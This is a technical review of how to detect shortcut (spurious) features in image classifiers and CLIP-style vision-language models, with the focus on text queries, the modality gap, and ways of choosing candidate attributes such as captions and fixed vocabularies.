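# Detecting spurious features in vision-language models with text queries instead of attribute labels

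## Shortcut features, and how they are found with attribute labels

A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, is a property of an input that a model uses to predict a class even though the property does not define the class. In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can do well on ordinary test photographs by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. In one, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

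To detect such a shortcut, people typically label each image for whether the suspect property is present, then compare the model's accuracy with and without it. Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, could reduce this work because they place images and sentences in one vector space. An auditor can therefore use a phrase such as "on grass" as the detector. The labelled method still matters because researchers use its benchmarks to evaluate the text-based methods.

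The literature is hard to search because several communities study the problem under different names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list shortcut learning, simplicity bias, distributional robustness and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals). They note that researchers mostly cite work from their own community.

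### Data, model and task

"The background is spurious" can be a claim about the data, about the model or about the task, and people often slide between them.

If 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset appear over water, anyone can find that out by counting, without a model. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut opportunity, and their toy experiment shows that whether a model uses it depends on more than the data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels were each enough to classify the training images, and any test images drawn the same way. The network's accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the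 whole image, so it could not have learned that shortcut, even from the same data.

Whether a feature ought to matter is a judgement about the task. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both. The correlation is spurious by this definition, but it predicts tides reasonably well. Of the 65 machine-learning papers they reviewed, very few used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a person, or could do harm.

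These grounds can conflict. Birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds, so a person might also treat water as a cue for "waterbird", but a model that relies on it will fail when the birds appear away from water. An auditor can count the correlation in the data and test what the model has learned, but someone still has to decide that the background should not count.

### The labelled audit

An attribute is any property of an image that can be named in words, such as a background, a co-occurring object or a facial expression. The audit needs both attribute labels, which are human records of whether the attribute is present in a given image, and class labels, which are human records of the category the model is supposed to predict.

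1. The auditor chooses an attribute, and people record its value for every test image.
2. The auditor sorts the images into groups, where a group holds all images that share one class and one attribute value. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups.
3. The auditor runs the model and computes its accuracy within each group.
4. The auditor reports the lowest of these figures, the worst-group accuracy, next to the average.

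In symbols, if $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$ and $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for image $x$,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Most of this literature uses two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, which took their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These counterexample images break the correlation between bird and background, so they can expose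 the shortcut. CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The class is hair colour (blond or dark) and the attribute is gender. The rare group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same architecture, a ResNet-50 image network, on each dataset in several ways. Their test results, as percentages, include these:

| Training | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
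|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Standard loss, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Standard loss, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and it needs attribute labels for the training images. All the Waterbirds models in the table were trained on the same skewed data, and their average accuracies are within about four points of each other, but their worst-group accuracies range from 6.7% to 86.0%. An auditor can therefore infer little from a 95% correlation in the training data about how much a given model depends on it.

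Average accuracy hides the failure because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. At that proportion, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The Waterbirds test set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups back to their training proportions when they report an average. Held-out images are essential because the standard Waterbirds model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so an audit on the training set would have shown no errors.

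Delzer and Bender observe that the group labels this procedure needs are rarely available in practice, and Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, call the usual collection and annotation of data labour-intensive. Delzer and Bender also found that validation sets often hold too few images from the rare groups to guide the choice of a model. Accuracy measured on so few images is imprecise. For example, an accuracy of 60% measured on 56 images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 points either way. An audit also covers only the attributes that somebody thought to label.

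The labeled attribute does not have to match the spurious one exactly, though. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct label and 37.8% for ordinary training. The experiment tested training, not auditing, but the result is mildly encouraging for text queries, which are also imperfect substitutes for human labels.

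### Contrastive pretraining and zero-shot classification

A text query is a word or sentence that a model's text encoder turns into a vector, so that the vector can serve as a detector for an attribute. Text queries depend on a kind of training that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) scaled up to produce CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained two networks together. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space they share is the joint embedding space.

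Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-text pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 for CLIP. The system scales every embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. For vectors of length 1 this is just the dot product: it equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the $N^2$ possible pairings, $N$ are real. Training pushes the similarity of the real pairs up and that of all the others down, by minimising

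$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}} \right].$$

The first term rewards picking the right text for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each text. The temperature $\tau$, which is learned during training, controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores. Training with this loss is called contrastive pretraining. The loss does not specify which part of a picture a caption refers to. If pictures with captions about cows also show grass, the encoders can use the grass to match them, and so learn a shortcut just as in ordinary training.

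To classify an image, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is a zero-shot classifier, which uses text embeddings as class weights and needs no training on the task. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

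The wording of a prompt matters a good deal, partly because a word like "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates.

The text encoder accepts any phrase, not just class names. An auditor can embed "a lake" or "a bamboo forest" as well as "waterbird", and measure how close an image's embedding is to each. Why this works needs explaining, because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, an offset known as the modality gap.

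### CLIP's own score on Waterbirds

CLIP is often both the model being audited and the tool used to audit it. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the B2T (Bias-to-Text) method, reports that zero-shot CLIP has an average accuracy of 72.7% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 50.3%, about chance for two classes. On CelebA, its average accuracy is 85.2% and its worst-group accuracy is 76.2%.

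The failure on Waterbirds is probably due in part to class names that describe the classes badly, and not only to the background. Average accuracy is also poor, about 25 points below that of the trained ResNet-50, and few people write "landbird" in a photo caption.

Other papers report different baselines for the same benchmark, and much of the difference comes from the choice of prompt and of backbone, the network inside the image encoder. A baseline is therefore hard to compare with others unless both are reported. Kim and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the words added to the class names. Terms that their method had linked to the model's errors, such as "forest", raised worst-group accuracy to 61.7%, while uninformative ones, such as "bird", lowered it to 45.4%. They used a ResNet-50, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, whereas many others use vision transformers, which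 cut an image into square patches and process the patches together.

### Do shortcuts go away with scale?

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets would not remove shortcuts, because they have systematic biases too. There is now much more evidence for vision-language models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 openly available models, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, as zero-shot classifiers on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as urban or country in composed images where both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong answer.

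Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where 0 means no relation. Many design choices vary together across 194 models, so comparisons in which only network size changed are more convincing. In those comparisons, a step up in size raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 4.2 points, though individual steps raised the UrbanCars figure almost as often as they lowered it. It seems safer to conclude that increasing size doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy than that it does harm.

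The amount of training data correlated more strongly, at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Curation also seems to help. Models trained on one filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on a web crawl of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit curation alone for that gap, which is too strong a claim because the two averages pool different architectures. The 2020 prediction therefore needs a qualification, since more and better data goes with weaker shortcuts but has not removed them. Three of the strongest models on ImageNet, all between 83% and 85%, scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group, so general accuracy does not reliably indicate which models are safe from shortcuts. The study leaves out proprietary systems and models above 3.6 billion parameters, so it cannot establish whether these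 findings apply to them.

### What an audit needs people to supply

Audits differ in how much human labelling they need, and papers are not always clear about this. The most demanding audits use attribute labels, as in the procedure of Sagawa and colleagues, which requires a class label and an attribute label for every image.

From class labels alone, an auditor can tell which predictions are wrong, but not what the misclassified images have in common. B2T, a method by Kim and colleagues, works in this setting by running a captioning model on the misclassified images of a class and looking for recurring words.

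At the level that uses only class names and text, the auditor needs no test images. Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings (called a linear probe if the classifier is linear and CLIP stays frozen), then feed it sentences such as "A photo of {species} on the ocean". The auditor knows the correct class because they wrote the sentence. Training the classifier still requires labeled images, so the level describes only the data the audit needs.

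In the remaining case, the auditor has images from the setting of interest but no class or attribute labels. The auditor cannot measure accuracy without class labels to check predictions against, but can still see which attributes go with high scores.

The term "no attribute labels" covers methods that use only class labels, only class names and text, or a pool of unlabelled images. A method described as label-free may therefore still need a person to have recorded the class of every test image.

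## Why a sentence can stand in for an image attribute

An audit without attribute labels works only if a phrase like "on water" has a higher cosine similarity with pictures of water than with other pictures. This is mostly true of CLIP, even though its text embeddings are far from all of its image embeddings. That distance has little effect when an auditor compares images with each other, because it is roughly the same for every image.

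### Turning a phrase into a detector

Let $x$ be the embedding of an image, $t_a$ the embedding of a phrase that names the attribute, and $t_0$ the embedding of a comparison phrase, all of length 1. The attribute score of the image is

$$s_a(x) = x^\top t_a - x^\top t_0 = x^\top (t_a - t_0).$$

The comparison phrase can be contrasting ("a bird on land") or neutral ("a bird"). Subtracting its cosine similarity with the image removes the effect of whatever the two phrases have in common. Without this step, an image could score highly for "a bird on water" just because it shows a bird clearly.

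The auditor can then rank the images by score, or choose a threshold and treat every image above it as having the attribute. Thresholding gives each image a pseudo-label, an attribute value assigned by a model instead of a person. With a contrasting phrase, zero is the obvious threshold, and the detector is a zero-shot classifier with two classes. A neutral phrase has no obvious threshold, so someone has to pick one, for instance by looking at the images near a candidate cut-off.

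The auditor also has to write out the contrasting phrase, because flipping the sign of the embedding for "on water" doesn't produce the embedding for "on land". *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for describing CLIP embeddings as short lists of words, and found that antonyms are not opposite vectors in CLIP's space.

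### The modality gap

A small example shows how a text query can work even when its vector is far from the image vectors. Suppose the space has three coordinates, which stand for water, land, and whether the input is an image or a text. Image A, a bird on water, is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Image B, a bird on land, is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The text "on water" is (0.8, 0, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1.

| Pair | Cosine | Dot product without the third coordinate |
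|---|---|---|
| Image A and "on water" | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Image B and "on water" | −0.36 | 0 |
| Image A and image B | 0.36 | 0 |

The query ranks the images correctly, even though image A is more similar to the other image, which shows a different background, than to its own description. The modality gap in this example is the difference between image A and its description, (0, 0, 1.2). Deleting the third coordinate closes the gap, and image A and its description become the same vector.

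The ranking is right even with the gap because the third coordinate adds 0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36 to every image-text score. Subtracting the score for a contrasting phrase removes this constant. If "on land" is (0, 0.8, −0.6), the attribute score is 0.28 − (−0.36) = 0.64 for image A and −0.64 for image B, the same as without a gap.

Comparing image-text cosines with image-image cosines gives misleading results, and this is a serious problem in real models. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, pooled images and captions, then searched the pool for the caption that matched an image or the image that matched a caption. CLIP and SigLIP (a similar family of models from Google) averaged 0.0002 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, because items of the same kind as the query ranked highest. Removing one direction from the embeddings raised the figure to 0.216.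 An auditor should therefore not rank example images and phrases together, or read a cosine of 0.28 as a weak match.

CLIP's training loss also helps explain why the gap persists. The loss compares each image-text similarity only with the other similarities for the same image or the same text, so adding a constant to all of them does not change it. A perfectly constant gap therefore does not directly increase the loss, although it uses up part of each vector's fixed length.

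The cause of the gap is less settled. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) summarises the best-known account, in which each untrained encoder maps its inputs into its own narrow cone and training fails to bring the cones together. However, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerges even in models that start without one. An auditor can leave this question open because only the shape of the gap in the trained model matters for a text query.

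### When a classifier treats texts like images

The example involved only cosines, but an auditor may also want to feed sentences to a classifier that somebody trained on images. Zhang and colleagues, whose method is called DrML, prove that this can work perfectly under idealised conditions. Let $y$ be the embedding of the caption that belongs to image $x$. They assume that:

- the gap is constant, so $x - y = g$ for every pair;
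- the gap is orthogonal to the variation among images, meaning that $g^\top x$ is the same number for every image;
- the images have zero mean in the remaining directions, so $\mathbb{E}[\Pi_g(x)] = 0$, where $\Pi_g$ deletes the part of a vector that lies along $g$.

Now train a linear classifier with weight matrix $W$ on images alone, by minimising a quadratic loss with a penalty on large weights:

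$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - \tilde{e}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The target $\tilde{e}_c$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, minus the average of such vectors over the data. The proposition is that $Wx = Wy$ for every image-text pair, so the classifier has the same loss on texts as on images.

The proof is short. By the second assumption, every image is $x = \Pi_g(x) + \tau g$ with the same number $\tau$. The targets and the $\Pi_g(x)$ both average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the loss splits into

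$$\tau^2 \lVert Wg \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\Pi_g(x) - \tilde{e}_c \rVert^2.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $Wg$. The first term and the weight penalty are both smallest when $Wg = 0$, so the best classifier ignores the gap direction. Then $Wx - Wy = Wg = 0$. Intuitively, all the training images have the same value along the gap, so that value can't help tell the classes apart.

The three-coordinate example meets the first two conditions but not the third, since the water and land coordinates of the two images average 0.4 each. When the third condition fails, a classifier can use the gap coordinate as an intercept, and $Wg$ may not be zero. If the gap is constant, each class score still shifts by the same amount for every text, which moves the threshold but keeps the texts in the right order. A gap that varies from pair to pair is more damaging because it can also change the order.

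### How constant is the gap?

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in a version of CLIP on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and object labels. For single photograph-caption pairs, the gap's length was 1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This length implies a cosine of about 0.30 between a photograph and its caption, close to the 0.28 in the example. The gap's direction varied much more, with a cosine of 0.70 between one pair's gap and the average gap. After averaging within each class, the length was 0.88 and the cosine was 0.94.

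These figures suggest a constant part and a variable part. The component along the average direction is about 0.83 in both cases (1.18 × 0.70 and 0.88 × 0.94). The remainder has a length of about 0.84 for a single pair, roughly equal to the constant part, but only 0.30 for a class average. This fits a model of a constant offset plus random noise, which *COMET* (2026), a study of audio and text embeddings, describes in its review of earlier work. Text queries should therefore be more reliable for comparing sets of images, where much of the noise averages out, than for labelling one image.

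The evidence for the proposition's other two conditions is mixed. The gap was close to orthogonal to the variation among images (the cosine averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06), but most unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For the zero-mean condition, Zhang and colleagues report that the coordinates of the mean image embedding, with the gap direction removed, average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Together, 512 coordinates of that size make a vector of length about 0.45, in a space where every embedding has length 1.

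Some of the variation is also systematic. In *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection*, Yi, He and colleagues (2024) found that gap vectors on ImageNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the mean gap of the whole dataset, but 0.85 with the mean gap of their own class. They concluded that one shared vector is a poor correction and used a separate one for each class. For an auditor, differences between classes are worse than noise because averaging over more images doesn't remove them. If waterbirds and landbirds have different gaps, a query for water could favour one class regardless of the background.

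*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) takes a more optimistic view because the distance between an image and its caption barely varies. This is weak evidence that the gap is a constant vector, since gaps of equal length can point in different directions, as they do in the measurements by Zhang and colleagues.

### Newer encoders

Studies from 2025 and 2026 indicate that the gap isn't limited to the original CLIP. SigLIP uses a different loss, which judges each image-text pair separately, and *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) proves that a gap remains in an idealised case. If all matching pairs have positive similarity and all mismatched pairs have negative similarity, as in the three-coordinate example, a flat boundary separates all the images from nearly all the texts. Larger encoders don't eliminate the gap either. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt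 CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that, in models trained with about 12 million pairs, the distance between the mean image and the mean text mostly shrank as either encoder grew, but rose slightly at the largest sizes.

Sharma and Saxena come closest to confirming a constant gap. Across 23 combinations of CLIP or SigLIP encoders with datasets, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and the mean text. The direction was nearly the same across datasets. But this finding is about the means, and we can infer little from it about how far individual pairs depart from them. After subtracting each modality's mean, they could still distinguish images from texts in 21 of the 23 cases.

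In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) investigated what separates image and text embeddings besides the difference between their means. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few learned directions, on six models including SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. Some directions, including those for colours, objects and actions, were active for both images and texts. Others were active for only one modality, such as those for badly cropped images or patterns of names in text. Shifting the two means together left the distributions separate, but deleting the single-modality directions merged them with little effect on retrieval.

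They also extend the argument behind DrML by proving that removing modality-specific information preserves rankings even if that information varies from input to input, provided that the image-specific and text-specific parts are orthogonal. So a text query can rank images correctly without a constant gap between image and text embeddings. Their experiments are less exact than the theorem because they used the autoencoder's reconstructions, which captured only about 74% to 89% of the variance in the original embeddings.

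In newer encoders, therefore, the offset between the image and text means is stable, but it is only part of the difference between images and texts. All of this applies to models with two separate encoders. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that in systems that feed image features into a language model, training pushes those features into the region of the text features, so the same geometry can't be assumed there.

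### From photographs to captions

Zhang and colleagues tested the transfer on MS-COCO. They trained a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to decide which of 80 kinds of object a photograph contains, then gave it the embeddings of the captions. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each object and averages the result over all the objects. Consistency is the percentage of predictions that agree between image and caption. "Centred" means they subtracted the mean image embedding from the image embeddings and the mean text embedding from the text embeddings.

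| Classifier | Macro F1 on images | Macro F1 on texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 4.4 | 4.4 | 86.4 |
| Linear | 67.9 | 54.3 | 96.4 |
| Linear, centred | 67.8 | 61.7 | 98.4 |
| Multi-layer network | 71.6 | 61.4 | 97.9 |
| Multi-layer network, centred | 71.3 | 63.6 | 98.1 |

Consistency is 96.4%, but a classifier with random weights already reaches 86.4%. Most photographs contain only a few of the 80 objects, and a classifier that always answered "absent" would be perfectly consistent but useless. Training reduces disagreements from 13.6% to 3.6%, but F1 is more informative here. The linear classifier keeps about four-fifths of its F1 score when applied to captions instead of images.

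Most of the 13.6-point drop comes from changing modality. Objects that the photographs show but the captions leave out seem to explain only a small part of it, since a linear classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the captions themselves reached a macro F1 of 66.3 on captions. Centring recovers 7.4 points of the drop for the linear classifier, with almost no loss on images.

However, accuracy on text is a poor estimate of accuracy on images. In a second test on ImageNet, the linear classifier trained on photographs scored 70.9% on photographs and 85.2% on sentences, or 87.5% with centring. The sentences were templates with the class name filled in, so they were easier to classify than photographs. A classifier trained on such sentences scored 99.7% on sentences but only 49.5% on photographs.

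Comparing models is harder still. Yi and colleagues tried to rank 43 vision-language models by how well they would classify images, using only measurements on generated texts. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.06, and correcting the texts with estimated gap vectors raised it only to 0.08. This is consistent with the MS-COCO result, which concerns how one classifier responds to different inputs. An auditor who tests whether "on water" raises a model's score for "waterbird" also compares inputs within one model, which is easier than comparing models.

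### When centring matters

Centring helps a classifier that has learned from images and then receives texts. For the attribute score $s_a(x)$ it does less. If $m$ is the mean image, then

$$(x - m)^\top (t_a - t_0) = x^\top (t_a - t_0) - m^\top (t_a - t_0),$$

and the last term is the same for every image. Subtracting the mean image therefore moves the threshold and leaves the ranking alone. Subtracting the mean text has no effect at all, because it cancels between the two phrases. With only one phrase, subtracting the mean text amounts to using an average text as the neutral phrase. In practice people often rescale the vectors to length 1 after centring, as Bhalla and colleagues do, and this can change the ranking because it stretches some images more than others.

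The threshold must be chosen carefully because phrases can differ in their position along the gap. In the three-coordinate example, suppose that "on land" is (0, 0.6, −0.8) instead. The scores become 0.76 for image A and −0.36 for image B, compared with 0.64 and −0.48 without the third coordinate. Every image's score shifts by 0.12 towards water, regardless of its background. The ranking is still right, but a threshold of zero now produces too many "water" labels.

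Sharma and Saxena show how large this effect can be. Subtracting the images' average position along the gap direction changed 27% of zero-shot predictions. About 7.8% of images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so the position of a class name along the gap sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. They also compared this operation with other ways of "removing the gap":

| Operation | Change in classification accuracy (points) | Change in image-text retrieval (mean recall, 0 to 1) |
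|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the gap direction | −2.1 | −0.069 |
| Delete the gap coordinate | −2.1 | −0.071 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −0.143 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean and rescale | +2.5 | −0.014 |

Only full centring improved classification, and nothing improved retrieval. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) similarly reports that moving text embeddings along the gap has inconsistent effects on performance. Ranking images by a phrase is a retrieval task, so an auditor who only needs a ranking probably doesn't need to correct the gap. An auditor who needs pseudo-labels should centre the embeddings and check the threshold by eye on some images.

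### Do embeddings add up?

So far the argument has treated "water" as a separate part of an image's embedding. A query for water could fail if CLIP represented "bird on water" as something unrelated to both "bird" and "water". Bhalla and colleagues ran a simple check on this. They pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedded the result, and looked for the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that best reproduced it from the embeddings of the two originals:

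$$z_{ab} \approx w_a z_a + w_b z_b.$$

On ImageNet images the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, so the combined embedding was roughly the average of its parts. The cosine between the reconstruction and the real embedding was 0.76, and results were similar on two other image datasets. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47 and the cosine was 0.88.

A cosine of 0.76 means that the two parts account for 0.76², or about 58%, of the squared length of the combined embedding. The other 42% lies in directions that neither original provides. Some of the 58% arises simply because all image embeddings resemble each other to a degree. If any two unrelated images had a cosine of 0.36, as in the three-coordinate example, the best combination of two of them would have a cosine of 0.44 with an unrelated third. The measured 0.76 is well above that, so the additivity is real but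 approximate.

The missing part could come from the blank canvas, the smaller size of the pasted images or their arrangement. Bhalla and colleagues find a similar shortfall when they rebuild image embeddings from words, and suggest that CLIP also encodes non-semantic properties that their vocabulary doesn't capture. If they are right, much of what is missing would matter little to a query about water. The check can't show whether they are right. It also uses two pictures side by side, which is an easier case than a bird sitting in a lake, where the object and the background overlap and affect each other's appearance.

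## Choosing the attributes to ask about

A text query can reveal a shortcut only if a person or program has named it, so an auditor needs a list of candidate attributes before scoring anything. The list can come from a person, a fixed vocabulary, captions of the audited images or a language model. All of these sources miss some attributes, and the automatic ones also produce words that describe the class itself, which the auditor has to filter out.

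### Hand-written lists and fixed vocabularies

DrML feeds a classifier sentences based on a person's list of suspect attributes. The list is short, every entry is meaningful, and the writer can pair each phrase with a contrasting one. But it contains only what the writer already suspects. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method that looks for shortcuts in a classifier's weights, objects that practitioners would have to think of every relevant combination of class and attribute, and so would miss the unexpected ones. Success on Waterbirds doesn't answer this objection, because anyone who has read about the dataset knows to include water and forest.

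A fixed vocabulary removes the need to guess. For SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues started from the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images with their text. They filtered out pornographic and similar material, then pruned the list with two rules based on CLIP's text embeddings:

- No two entries may have a cosine similarity above 0.9, which removes near-synonyms.
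- A two-word phrase goes if its cosine with the average of its two separate words is above 0.9, since it then adds little to them.

The attribute list contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party". Nobody chose them for a particular task, so the same list works for any set of images.

The rules also exclude some useful attributes from the vocabulary. Păduraru and colleagues found that "reading a newspaper" was the phrase most associated with the ImageNet class "crossword", but it is too long to be an entry, although "newspaper" could be one. Technical terms that rarely appear in web captions are probably missing too. An auditor of a content-moderation model might need the words that the first filter removed.

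With 15,000 candidates, some will also match a class by accident. When Păduraru and colleagues ran SpLiCE on CelebA, its attributes for blond hair included "dolly", "turban" and "tennis", and those for other hair included "amy", "kate" and "cuff". A person has to decide which entries in such a list are worth testing.

### Words from captions

Candidate attributes can come from captions of the audited images. B2T, a method by Kim and colleagues, looks for recurring words in the captions of a class's misclassified images. It generates the captions with ClipCap and extracts keywords with YAKE, which returns up to 20 keywords of at most three words each. The choice of extractor seems to matter little, since another algorithm and a simple word count also found "man" for CelebA, "forest" for waterbirds and "water" for landbirds.

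B2T captions misclassified images, so it needs counterexamples on which the shortcut causes errors. WASP avoids this limit by captioning the whole dataset with GIT-Large. It then uses YAKE to extract the top 256 phrases at each of two length settings, three words and five. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) also captions the whole training set, but keeps only nouns and adjectives. This captures objects and colours well but discards most words for actions.

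A captioner leaves out much of what an image shows, and the omitted details never become candidate attributes. Its training data also affects its wording. The captions that ClipCap learned from used general terms in place of specific names, which probably explains why B2T's keywords for Waterbirds include "biological species". The captions can be useless for unfamiliar kinds of images. Kim and colleagues got "broken nose" for a chest X-ray and "city from the air" for satellite pictures, and concluded that such domains need a specially trained captioner.

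Captions can also be plausible but wrong. Zheng and colleagues note that a model might describe a lemon on a tree as a yellow bird. They can tolerate such errors because they use the words to retrain a classifier, and a wrong word may still pick out similar images. Errors are a bigger problem for an auditor who reports the words to other people.

In one of B2T's lists for landbirds, "seagull" scored higher than "beach" or "water". A seagull is not a landbird, so the captioner had probably inferred the species from the beach. If so, the captioner relies on the same shortcut as the classifier being audited. The keyword still helps a person suspect the right feature here, but only because they can work out where the keyword came from.

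### How much the captioner matters

Kim and colleagues ran B2T with five captioners and recorded the keywords each produced. The keyword "man" came from misclassified blond people in CelebA, the forest-related keywords from misclassified waterbirds, and the water-related keywords from misclassified landbirds.

| Keyword | ClipCap | BLIP | CoCa | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
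| forest | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| bamboo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| woods | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| rainforest | yes | no | no | no | no |
| beach | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ocean | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| boat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| lake | yes | no | no | no | no |

Any of the five would have led an auditor to gender and to both types of background. Many of the differences are unimportant, since a query for "forest" should find most of the images that a query for "rainforest" would. Missing "boat" is more serious because a boat is a separate object that a model could rely on even when little water is visible. Kim and colleagues suggest combining captioners, and ClipCap and BLIP together would cover all nine words.

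The comparison is less reassuring about attributes that are hard to see. The table lists only words that at least one captioner found, so it can't show what all five missed. The shortcuts in these two datasets are also easy to see, since a background fills most of the picture and a face makes gender obvious.

The results may also vary with settings other than the captioner. The table shows no "ocean" keyword for ClipCap, but "ocean" has the highest score in the paper's full list of landbird keywords, for which ClipCap is the default captioner. An auditor should therefore not treat a word's absence from one list as evidence that the model does not use the attribute.

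### Proposals from a language model

A language model can propose attributes from class names alone, such as the trees that often appear near mountain bikes, but class names don't indicate that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds include bamboo. Giving the model captions of the images helps. Păduraru and colleagues describe an earlier method, Lg, which uses the captions to prompt a language model for concepts that might correlate with each class. The proposals can then reflect the actual dataset, though they are still likely to miss details that the captioner omitted.

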